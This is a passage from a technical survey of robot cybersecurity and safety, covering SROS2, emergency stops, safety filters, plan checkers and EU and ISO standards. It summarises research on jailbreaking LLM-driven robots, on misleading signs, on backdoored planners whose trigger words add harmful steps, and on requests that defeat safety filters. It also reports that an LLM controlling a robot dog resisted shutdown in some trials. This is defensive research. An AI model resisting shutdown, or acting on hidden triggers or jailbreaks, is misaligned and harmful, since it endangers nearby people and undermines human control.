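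A separate message layer underneath carries the data. The default is DDS (Data Distribution Service), an industry standard from aerospace and defence with optional security functions. In 2025 the ROS 2 community gave an alternative, Zenoh, the same top level of support. The measurements and flaws below concern DDS and may not apply to robots that use Zenoh.

SROS2 is a set of tools for switching on and configuring the security functions of DDS. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, developed them with an emphasis on ease of use, arguing that robot security will suffer if the tools are hard to use. They demonstrated the method on a TurtleBot3, a small research robot with standard navigation software. The owner's main steps are:

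1. Set up a certificate authority, a trusted key that signs all the others.
2. Give each node its own key and a certificate that identifies it.
3. Write and sign a permission file for each node, listing the topics it may publish or read.
4. Switch on security, after which the nodes authenticate each other and encrypt their messages.

Messages travel unencrypted unless the owner takes these steps, which also let the owner allow only the navigation node to publish driving commands. But the permission file covers topics, not message content, so it can't stop the navigation node from commanding a dangerous speed.

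Several studies have looked at the added delay:

- *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found that SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some cases on a wired network.
- *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that DDS security raised the average delay for small messages, because encryption and integrity checks have a fixed cost per message. The system monitored patients and was not a robot.
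- *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* compared DDS security, a VPN (an encrypted tunnel between networks) and the two together, and points out that a VPN's encryption and routing can add a delay of their own.

As messages grew larger, encryption added more delay in the 2018 study, but the gap between secured and unsecured messages narrowed in the 2026 study. Differences in hardware and software may explain the conflicting results, so designers should measure the delay on their own robot.

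If security adds half a millisecond to each message, then at the closing speed of 2.6 metres per second the gap shrinks by an extra 1.3 millimetres, which is too little to justify leaving the protection off. Balancing tolerates less delay. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), four-legged robots exchange control messages 100 to 1,000 times a second. At the upper end, half a millisecond is half the time available for each message. Designers may prefer to keep such messages on an internal connection that outsiders can't reach.

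SROS2 has also had serious flaws. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), built a simplified model of how ROS 2 nodes communicate and used a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations of given rules. They assumed that the owner had configured everything correctly but that an attacker controlled one robot in a group. They found four vulnerabilities and confirmed them in simulation and on real robots. A compromised robot could send messages to topics closed to it, read confidential messages, learn about the security settings and keep permissions that the owner had withdrawn.

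The maintainers of ROS 2 acknowledged the flaws and adopted a way to revoke certificates. The 2026 survey of four-legged robots still lists inadequate revocation as a weakness, though current versions may not all have it. An owner can test for it by withdrawing one robot's permissions and checking whether the others still accept its messages.

Deng and colleagues also proposed a stronger form of encryption that hides a message's intended receivers. It added about 4 milliseconds to each message and raised processor use in a navigation task from 42.5% to 62.9%. They regard the delay as negligible because cloud-connected robots already cope with delays of seconds. A 4-millisecond delay adds only about 10 millimetres to the distance a robot must keep, but the delay grows with every node that passes a message on. If five nodes each added 4 milliseconds, the distance would increase by 52 millimetres.

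Neither SROS2 nor the stronger encryption guarantees that a message arrives. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't stop an insider who floods the system with messages. An emergency stop that travels only as a ROS 2 message could therefore fail even if its authentication were perfect.

### Why an emergency stop should not wait for a password

Requiring a password for an emergency stop would be a mistake, although asking for one before a dangerous action is normally good security practice. If typing the password took five seconds, an arm moving at 1.0 metre per second could travel five metres. A frightened person may mistype the password, and a visitor won't know it.

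If the stop button needs no login, anyone in the building can halt production. But they have to be there to press it, and colleagues can see who did it. A login makes more sense for restarting the robot, which puts people at risk and is seldom urgent. An owner can apply the same rule to other controls by letting anyone take actions that reduce danger and requiring authentication for those that increase it.

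A wireless stop button has to authenticate itself to the robot, because otherwise any transmitter in range could stop the machine. The person pressing it doesn't have to prove their identity. If the button's key has expired, the robot should not start work, so that nobody discovers the problem in an emergency. The stop function must always keep working, even when the system locks an account after several wrong passwords.

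Automatic responses to intruders need similar care. A company's security software may isolate a suspicious computer from the network within seconds, which is usually right for an office laptop. But if the isolated computer carries a robot's stop messages, the robot must stop when it loses the connection. The safety engineer should therefore approve all automatic responses before anyone switches them on.

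### When stopping is dangerous

These rules make sense only if a stopped robot is safer than a moving one. During surgery, that depends on what the robot is doing. An arm that freezes makes no new cut, but its instrument stays inside the patient and may be gripping tissue. Cutting the power could be worse if the arm sagged. The surgeon still has to finish the operation, and the Raven II experiments showed that an attacker could keep a robot from restarting.

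The requirement for a surgical robot should therefore do more than tell it to stop. It could specify that the arms hold still, that staff at the table can release and withdraw the instruments by hand, and that no network message can prevent either. If an intrusion is suspected, the robot might sound an alarm first so that the surgeon can choose a safe moment to disconnect. But if the commands themselves are false, waiting is dangerous, and the arms should hold still at once.

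A walking robot needs power and working software to stop. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens researchers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this with a Unitree G1 that carried small cubes in a work area of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone interrupted the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety PLC sent a stop message by radio, and the robot's balancing software stopped it upright. The robot stayed there until an operator reset the system.

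They give the following times for each stage:

| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Safety PLC's input module reads the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety PLC runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms; timeout after at most 192 ms |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

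Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum if the radio message takes 39 milliseconds. If the message takes the full 192 milliseconds, the sum is almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the work area. Adding half a millisecond for authentication would make no practical difference here.

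The researchers also interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each. The robot stopped without falling in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out a fall in about one stop out of five. The outcome depends on the robot's posture. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly, but in mid-step it first has to put its foot down, and an abrupt halt may make it fall.

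A comparable stop system for ordinary machines ends in two contactors with a calculated rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The G1 instead uses balancing software that runs on a computer without a safety rating. Nobody has established the software's failure rate, so Ding and colleagues do not claim a performance level for the complete system.

A humanoid robot can reach a state from which it can no longer stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated stops from many points in a task and recorded whether the robot reached a stable standing posture without falling or hitting anything. They trained a neural network on the results to estimate the chance of a safe stop from the robot's current state. If the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, the robot stops automatically while it still can do so safely. The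 team also ran the monitor on a real G1.

Such a monitor could reduce accidental falls, but it adds software that an intruder might alter, and it relies on the robot's readings of its own joints and balance. The balancing program, the monitor and those readings should be treated as safety functions, with the same limits on who may change them as apply to a protective field. Outsiders must also be unable to trigger a stop. Because no security measure can guarantee that the balancing software keeps working, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and adding physical protection against falls.

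## Checking robots whose movements are chosen by AI software

Even an authenticated request can be dangerous to carry out. This matters little for a platform that only drives between fixed stations, but much more for a robot whose software interprets spoken requests or camera images and then plans the movements. Such a robot can respond to a permitted request or an ordinary object with a harmful action, even if no one has broken into its systems.

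### Harm without a break-in

Many of these robots use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a planner that turns a request into a list of actions. If a person asks for a sliced apple, for example, the planner produces steps such as finding the apple, putting it on a cutting board and grabbing a knife (DeGeurin, 2026, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*). Other robots use a vision-language-action model, which converts images and words directly into movements. A firewall can't check requests to either kind of robot against a short list of permitted commands, because people can ask for almost anything.

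In 2024, researchers showed that they could jailbreak such robots into dangerous acts, much as people had already jailbroken chatbots. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that RoboPAIR, an automated method, had a 100% success rate against a four-legged robot, a wheeled robot and a simulated self-driving car. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists blocking emergency exits and deliberately colliding with people among the results.

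Later work found that a request can lead a robot to cause harm without sounding harmful. According to *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026), language models reason well about text but struggle to foresee what a series of actions will do in the physical world. An attacker can also put misleading words in the robot's surroundings, for example on a sign, without needing a password. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes such attacks on AI models for self-driving cars and drones.

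### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is software that changes a planned movement when it would break a safety rule, such as a minimum distance. It works between the planner and the motors, and it applies the same rule whoever made the request. Many times a second, it goes through these steps:

1. It receives the planned movement, u_plan, for example a speed and a direction.
2. It calculates the safety margin, h. For a distance rule, this is the distance to the nearest person or obstacle minus the minimum distance.
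3. It works out which movements would keep the margin from shrinking too fast.
4. From these, it selects the movement closest to the plan and sends it to the motors.

Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, give a standard formula for this. In its simplest form, it is:

u_safe = the movement u that minimises ‖u − u_plan‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The expression ‖u − u_plan‖² measures how far a movement departs from the plan, and dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes. The constant α sets how fast the margin may shrink. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so the robot slows down as it approaches the limit.

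As an illustration, suppose a robot plans to drive straight at a standing person at 1.0 metre per second. The minimum distance is 0.5 metres and α is 1 per second. The margin then shrinks at the robot's own speed, so the rule limits the speed to the distance minus 0.5:

| Distance to the person | Margin | Highest permitted speed | Speed the filter sends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s, as planned |
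| 1.3 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, their approach also shrinks the margin at that speed. At a distance of 1.3 metres, the robot's highest permitted speed towards the person is 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 metres per second, so it has to back away. If a wall is behind it, no movement satisfies the rule.

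The mathematical guarantee that the robot will keep its distance therefore holds only if the robot starts with a positive margin, a permitted movement exists at every moment, and the motors carry out the corrected command accurately. Yamaguchi and colleagues state this last assumption explicitly.

The measured distances must also be accurate. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by rolling a ball through a room while a robot mapped the room. A simple map made from the raw sensor readings marked only 10.9% of the occupied area as occupied, while their method marked 97.8%. A filter that relied on the simple map would have treated most of the occupied area as free space.

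The stored values of α and the minimum distance need the same protection from tampering as the dimensions of a protective field.

### Seven filters that failed after ordinary requests

*Not an Accident* tested whether someone could defeat a humanoid's safety filter without changing anything in the robot. The attacker was an ordinary user who asked the robot to do one more task before finishing its current one. The robot could do either task safely, but when it returned to the original task after the added one, the filter could no longer keep it safe.

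The researchers found such failures in all seven filters they examined. Because they chose the obstacle's position themselves in these first simulations, the result shows that the failures exist but not how often they would occur.

The cause was a setting for how quickly the filter must restore a lost margin. If the required rate is too low, an arm that is already moving fast can hit the obstacle before the correction takes effect. If it is too high, the required correction exceeds what the motors can deliver, and the filter finds no permitted movement. In one case, raising the setting prevented the failure, but raising it further brought the failure back. The safe range was narrow and differs between tasks and obstacles, so a manufacturer can't simply choose a good value before selling the robot.

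When no movement satisfies every rule, four of the seven filters relax the rules, with a penalty for each relaxation, so that they can always select a movement. That movement may not be safe, and these four filters failed as well.

A larger test compared an automated search for harmful task requests with a random search, but the paper gives inconsistent results for it. According to the abstract, the automated search found three times as many attacks as the random search, while the introduction gives 1.86 times as many. The results table matches the introduction, listing 3,277 attacks for the automated search and 1,760 for the random one.

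The number of vulnerable scenarios is also inconsistent. The text describes 35, five for each filter, but the table lists 40. The table's success rates fit 40, because 125 trials per scenario would make 5,000 in total, and 3,277 successes is 65.5% of that. Either way, both searches found at least one attack in every scenario, as expected, because the researchers had included only scenarios they already knew to be vulnerable.

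They then repeated one randomly chosen attack per filter on a real Unitree G1, moving only its upper body near a stationary obstacle. All seven attacks caused the same kind of failure as in simulation. In the example the paper describes in detail, the robot's arm hit the obstacle. More tests would have been risky because a collision could ruin the robot, which costs about $50,000.

An attacker would need to know a lot in advance, including the filter's settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's current task. Someone could learn the settings by buying the same model, and a visitor to a hospital or restaurant could see the obstacles. But the study left out the errors robots make in locating themselves and their surroundings, which might cause a carefully chosen request to fail. The researchers acknowledge they can't estimate how common the problem is.

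### Hidden triggers in the planner

Someone may also tamper with the planner before the owner receives it. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues built planners that work normally until a request contains a particular word, and then add harmful steps to the plan (*MuTRAP*, 2025; presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026).

The attack changes a small set of extra parameters that adapt the main language model to a particular job, such as kitchen work, and leaves the model itself untouched. The attacker trains these parameters or supplies the data used to train them, so a company that buys either from someone else could install the trigger without knowing it.

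The team tested seven openly available models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters, on household tasks:

| Request | What the team measured | Result across the seven models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a trigger word | Share of the intended harmful steps that appeared in the plans | 97.3–100% |
| Without a trigger word | Accuracy in leaving out harmful steps | 99.4–100% |

In a household simulator, five of the tampered planners each had a slightly higher average success rate on six ordinary tasks than their untampered versions. An owner who tried out such a robot with everyday requests would probably not notice the tampering.

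The team also ran a tampered planner on a real robot, a UR5e arm on a wheeled base. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger word, the robot carried out a plan that ended with it cutting a toy hand with a toy knife. The demonstration shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but the team could not test larger commercial models, which might respond differently.

Restricting who may give the robot orders would not remove the trigger, because an authorised user could say the word without knowing what it does. Searching requests for suspicious words may not be enough either. *Silent Sabotage* (Yang, 2026) describes a trigger made up of a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions. That trigger worked almost every time, though only in simulation.

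### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A distance rule might keep a knife away from a hand, but it can't detect a plan that causes harm without a collision. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, puts the cup on a table and later serves coffee in it. Each step may look harmless by itself, especially if dozens of other steps come between them.

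PROTEA, the Binghamton team's proposed defence, uses a second language model as a judge. It first reduces the description of the room to the objects involved in the plan. The judge then examines the plan one action at a time. After each safe action, PROTEA updates the description so it can keep track of changes such as the bleach in the cup. If the judge finds a harmful action, the robot stops carrying out the plan.

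To test it, the team started with 750 household plans and created harmful versions by inserting behaviours from a set of 91 that they had written. They measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge detected. For comparison, the same models also judged each complete plan in a single pass:

| Judge | Precision, single pass | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, single pass | Recall, PROTEA |
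| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

For these three models, PROTEA mostly added false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, about 31 of every 100 alarms were false, compared with 7 in a single pass. Altaweel and colleagues explain that the models began to treat individual steps, such as walking towards a bin, as suspicious.

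PROTEA was more useful for three models that had missed many harmful plans when checking them in a single pass. LLaMA3.3-70B had detected 78.7% of the harmful plans, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. PROTEA substantially improved all three, even when harmless steps separated the harmful ones. A designer would therefore have to test the particular model chosen as the judge. As with the detector for the surgical robot, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of all alarms in everyday use than in the test.

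These figures don't show how well PROTEA would detect a MuTRAP attack, because the test plans did not come from tampered planners. The paper's demonstration on a real robot doesn't show this either. It was meant to prove that a robot can carry out a harmful plan, in this case throwing away a container of medicine.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six other defences in simulated homes, using 300 harmful and 300 safe instructions. They disguised the harmful ones with five known attack methods. The results for three of the defences, with GPT-4o as the planner, show how much they differ:

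| Defence | Attacks in which it intervened | Attacks that caused harm | Safe requests it blocked | Time per task, relative to no defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 1 |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for each action | 19.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision: a trained model that reads the request | 60.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | About 1 |
| RoboSafe: a language model that checks each action | 92.8% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 4.45 |

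RoboSafe intervened about as often in safe requests as in attacks, although it appears to be the strongest defence. Blocking 91% of all requests at random would have reduced the share of attacks that caused harm from 47.7% to about 4.3%, slightly better than RoboSafe managed. Llama Guard let through more attacks but was much better at telling them apart from safe requests. Giving it the camera image as well as the text raised the share of attacks that caused harm to 28.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household objects in the picture made the requests look safe.

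A robot can also refuse only the harmful part of a request. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleGraph, a system that splits a request into parts, discards the harmful ones and checks a plan for the rest against safety rules. It also looks for parts that are harmless alone but dangerous together. No attack succeeded in either of two benchmarks. In the harder one, which had 97 long requests, RuleGraph completed the legitimate task in 83.5% of cases.

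No attack succeeded in 97 requests, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate for similar requests. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who studies RuleGraph and adapts. RuleGraph and PROTEA both rely on a description of the robot's surroundings, so they can approve a dangerous plan if the description is wrong.

### Looking further ahead

The filters in *Not an Accident* consider only the next movement, so they may avoid one obstacle by moving the robot into a position from which it can't avoid another. A predictive filter plans several steps ahead and applies the safety rule to all of them. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' version, each planned step must preserve at least a fixed fraction ρ of the margin before it:

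h_next ≥ ρ × h_now

If ρ is 0.9 and the margin is 1 metre, the next three steps must leave at least 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 metres.

Planning ahead takes computing time, and people keep moving in the meantime. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a predictive filter for the four-legged Unitree Go2 that plans five footsteps ahead, but only three times a second. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about half a metre between plans. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore add a faster, ordinary filter that corrects the commands between plans. They ran this combination on real four-legged and humanoid robots among moving obstacles, with all sensors and computers on board.

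Researchers have tried several other filters on a real G1:

- *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) reports a 100-second test in which a person steered the robot among stationary obstacles. The predictive filter turned the robot to fit through a gap that was too narrow for it in its normal orientation.
- *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes moving a filter from simulation to the real robot, where it corrects the speed and direction of walking.
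- *FAITH* (2026) presents a filter trained to reduce harm when no safe movement exists. The robot regained its balance after a light push while avoiding nearby boxes, but the researchers measured no failure rate and offer no formal guarantee.

These tests used obstacles and pushes, not requests chosen to make a filter fail. Most of the filters control only how the robot moves across the floor, whereas the G1 attacks in *Not an Accident* involved the robot's upper body. A filter that looks ahead addresses one cause of those failures, but building one that always keeps a safe movement available is still an open research problem, according to *Not an Accident*.

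### How the defences compare

Each defence covers a different danger:

| Defence | What it can prevent | Main weakness | Tests on real robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter for the next movement | Collisions | May run out of safe movements | Yes; seven failed on a G1 in selected scenarios |
| Predictive filter | Collisions that need early action | Depends on an accurate map and enough computing time | Yes, but without an attacker |
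| Plan check | Harmful plans, even without a collision | False alarms and missed attacks | None that stopped a harmful plan in the studies above |
| Limit on who may add tasks | Badly timed requests from strangers | Does not stop hidden triggers or misleading signs | Proposed for humanoids but not tested |
| Independent stop | Continued movement near people | Cannot recognise harm without a collision | Yes; normal on industrial arms, with a few trials on a G1 |

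The simplest defence proposed in *Not an Accident* is to forbid new tasks once the robot has a schedule. This would make it much harder for an attacker to put the robot into a bad position at the right moment, but it would also make the robot less useful. A hospital robot, for example, could not fetch a glass of water on its way to deliver medicine. A compromise would be to let only staff add tasks, but this would not help if a staff member unknowingly made a harmful request.

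An independent safety controller with its own sensors does not interpret language, so no wording can keep it from stopping the robot. The AI software must have no way to change or delay that stop. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that an LLM controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials.

For a fixed arm or a low platform, an independent stop is the best protection against collisions. It is less independent on a humanoid, which needs its balancing software to stop safely. On any robot, the stop does not prevent dangers such as bleach in a coffee cup, which the plan check has to catch. Those checks still miss many attacks, so it would be sensible to keep bleach and knives out of the robot's reach unless its work requires them.

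## Comparing the robot with safety standards and laws

An engineer who has protected a robot against attack must still convince customers and authorities that it is safe enough to sell. Engineers usually do this by following a standard, a technical document agreed on by manufacturers, users, safety bodies and other interested groups. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them compulsory, but a court may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

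In Europe, the law sets the goals, and standards offer one way to reach them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and will apply to most robots sold to businesses. A manufacturer who wants to sell a machine under it has to do the following:

1. Assess the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse.
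2. Remove each hazard or, if that is impossible, reduce the risk.
3. Check the machine against the regulation's essential health and safety requirements.
4. Declare that the machine meets them and attach the CE marking.

Harmonised standards make the third step easier. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard that doesn't cover cybersecurity therefore can't help a manufacturer show that a robot resists tampering.

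Robot arms are not on the regulation's list of machines that need special procedures, so their manufacturers can normally do the whole assessment themselves. A CE marking on an arm is therefore usually the manufacturer's own declaration, not the result of an outside inspection. An independent body must take part if a safety function uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation's definitions don't include this phrase, so it is debatable whether it covers a person detector that learned from data before sale and never changes afterwards.

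### ISO 10218 in 2011 and 2025

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which legally counts as partly completed machinery because it has no specific task yet. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool, the fence and the other machines. The company that assembles the installation is called the integrator.

A robot arm could meet the 2011 edition without any protection against attackers. In the foreword to the new part 1, ISO (2025) lists added cybersecurity requirements "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The standard would therefore cover tampering with a speed limit but not theft of production data.

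Part 1 has one clause on cybersecurity in the robot's design and another on what the manufacturer must tell users about it. The design clause is less than a page long, since it begins on the same page as the clauses before and after it, while the annex on measuring the force of small robots takes up about eight pages. Trade summaries disagree on whether the new edition makes IEC 62443, a much longer series of security standards, compulsory. The free preview can't settle this because it gives only the titles of the two clauses. The design clause is too short to contain a full set of security requirements, but it could refer to a standard that does.

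A buyer for whom this matters should read the full text because summaries can be unreliable, although part 2 alone costs 227 Swiss francs. Even ISO's own sales page for part 2 (ISO, 2025) lists refined definitions of "anti-bribery functions" among the revision's changes, which evidently belong to another standard.

The revision also explicitly states functional safety requirements that the earlier edition only implied, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition has separate clauses on setting the parameters of safety functions and on communications, both of which an attacker might target. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside an arm depends on the whole application. Security also depends on the whole application, since an arm that is safe on an isolated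 network may not be safe on one with a remote service link.

### Robots outside ISO 10218

ISO 10218 assumes a workplace that the public can't enter and where everyone near the robot is a working adult. Part 2 therefore excludes many robots, and other rules cover most of them:

| Excluded from ISO 10218-2 | Main rules that apply instead |
| --- | --- |
| Medical and healthcare robots, prosthetics and similar aids | Medical device law; IEC 80601-2-77 for surgical robots |
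| Service robots that the public can approach, and consumer robots | ISO 13482 for personal care robots; GB/T 45502-2025 in China |
| Robots that lift or transport people | ISO 13482 for some personal carriers; rules for lifting equipment |
| Cranes, forklift trucks and other multi-purpose lifting machines | Standards for each type of machine |
| Police and military robots | Mostly the buyer's own requirements |
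| Underwater, airborne and space robots | Rules for those environments |

Part 2 also leaves out the hazards of driving around. If somebody mounts an arm on a mobile platform, ISO 10218 can cover the arm's movements but not the platform's. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers platforms such as the MiR250.

These rules differ widely in how they address the risk of attackers. EU medical device law requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software, and to specify the security measures a hospital needs to run it. ISO 13482 dates from 2014 and concentrates on hazards such as collisions and instability. China's GB/T 45502-2025 directly addresses the information security of service robots, but the "T" in its name means that it is recommended, not compulsory.

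Walking robots fit none of these standards well. ISO's committee draft on dynamically stable robots notes that cutting the power can make a robot fall, but it covers only industrial robots. A humanoid sold for housework would need a combination of standards written mostly for other machines.

### IEC 62443 and its security levels

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. The owner of a plant divides it into zones, which are groups of devices that need the same protection, and conduits, which are the connections between them. Each zone then gets a target security level according to the attacker it has to withstand:

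- **Level 1:** someone who causes harm by accident or through casual misuse.
- **Level 2:** a deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- **Level 3:** an attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and specialist knowledge of control systems.
- **Level 4:** an attacker with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialist knowledge and high motivation.

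The requirements fall into seven areas, including authentication, integrity, confidentiality and availability, and a zone can have a different security level for each. The network that carries a robot's scanner readings might need level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality, because no one gets hurt if an outsider sees the readings.

The series also distinguishes the level a product is capable of from the level an installation achieves. A safety controller capable of level 2 won't achieve it if the installer keeps a default password. A certificate for the controller is therefore useful evidence about the product, but the owner still has to check how it was installed.

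Two guidance documents connect this approach with machine safety. ISO/TR 22100-4 explains to machine manufacturers how IT security relates to their ordinary risk assessment. It is a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements. IEC TS 63074 covers how security weaknesses in safety-related control systems could affect safety functions. It is a technical specification, which can set requirements but has not gone through all the steps of a full international standard.

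### Why a security level is not a performance level

Performance levels don't convert directly to security levels, so a table can't simply assign security level 2 to every safety function with performance level d. A performance level limits a failure rate, while a security level describes a kind of attacker, and attacks have no failure rate. According to the introduction to CENELEC's *prEN 50742* (2025), a draft European standard on protecting machines from tampering, nobody can predict the probability that someone will use a vulnerability maliciously.

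Improving the performance level can leave the security level unchanged, and vice versa. For example, a second channel running the same program may raise the performance level without improving security. A digital signature on the settings makes tampering harder but does not make a contactor last longer.

The severity of a possible injury matters for both scales, so engineers can reasonably use the same severity estimate for each. They then need to consider access separately, because two identical arms with level d protection need very different security if one has no outside connection and the other accepts remote service over the internet.

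### Protection against corruption

In the Machinery Regulation, "corruption" means the alteration of software, data or signals. The 2006 directive already required control systems to withstand external influences, but it did not mention attackers. The new regulation includes "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" among the influences that a control system must withstand, where appropriate to the risks. Its main requirements for a connected robot are:

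- Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer has to identify the software and data that the robot needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. Hardware that gives access to critical software needs similar protection.
- The robot must always be able to show which safety software it has installed.
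- It must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.
- Its log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.
- A wireless failure must not create a hazard, and nothing may prevent the robot from stopping after a stop command.

These provisions cover much of what would appear on a dependency list, including the dimensions of a protective field and the program in a safety controller. However, the terms "adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave a lot to judgement. A default password on a safety controller would be hard to justify, because researchers have publicly shown what an intruder can do with such a password. It is less clear whether the manufacturer of a warehouse robot has to foresee an attack by a state, as suspected in some cases of industrial sabotage.

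A manufacturer can foresee that an attacker will try a published password without knowing whether this will happen once a year or once a decade.

### The standard that is meant to fill in the details

The draft prEN 50742 is meant to help manufacturers meet these requirements. Stein and Sonnenburg (2025), in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, write that it should suit products from cordless screwdrivers to machine tools. This range may explain why the draft offers two routes. Manufacturers who already use IEC 62443 can build on three of its parts, which cover the development process, components and complete systems. Others can follow a separate method designed for machinery.

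This separate method gives each safety function a safety-related security level from 0 to 3. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, the manufacturer considers how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker might be and how much time they would have. Level 0 suits a completely isolated network. IBF Solutions says level 3 is for a "highly probable or almost guaranteed attack", which is hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that nobody can predict the probability. The ratings make more sense as a ranking of how easy an attack would be, much like Ladkin's five levels.

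The draft doesn't apply to machinery installed before its publication, and it doesn't address the user's role. It covers a machine's interfaces to outside services but not the services themselves. The flaw that exposed Shark vacuums was in the manufacturer's cloud service, so a similar flaw in the cloud service of an industrial fleet would be outside the standard. The robot would still have to remain safe when the service sent it a false command.

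As of 5 October 2026, the standard was in its final vote. Even if approved, it would not create the legal presumption until the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Manufacturers may therefore have to comply from 20 January 2027 without a harmonised standard on protection against corruption.

This could affect suppliers of safety parts more than robot arm manufacturers. Under the regulation, manufacturers of person-detection devices and safety logic units may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. On a strict reading, a company that sells laser scanners or safety PLCs separately will need an independent assessment until a harmonised standard also covers protection against corruption.

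### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Machinery Regulation concerns hazards to people, while the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of almost any product with a data connection. It also covers the manufacturer's cloud services if the product needs them to function, so it could apply to a flaw like the one at Shark. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own law.

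Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the Act's first technical requirements. Manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and default configurations must be secure unless a business customer agrees otherwise. This exception could matter for robots, since an integrator might ask for open settings to make installation easier and then forget to close them. The Act also requires protection against unauthorised changes to commands, programs and settings. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities during a support period, which is normally at least five years, though many industrial arms run for much longer.

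NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that these duties took effect on schedule.

A flaw that researchers have found but no attacker has used does not trigger this reporting duty. Most robot flaws known today are of this kind, including the 38 that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found with an AI tool. If manufacturers eventually report few attacks on robots, that will be better evidence that attacks are rare than the present lack of records, though still incomplete, because manufacturers can report only what they know about.

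Standards for the Act are also late. An unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), reports that one part of the main series is not due until autumn 2027, shortly before the Act applies in full. It adds that the Official Journal is unlikely to cite several parts of IEC 62443, so following those parts would not automatically give a manufacturer the legal presumption of conformity.

### What applies when

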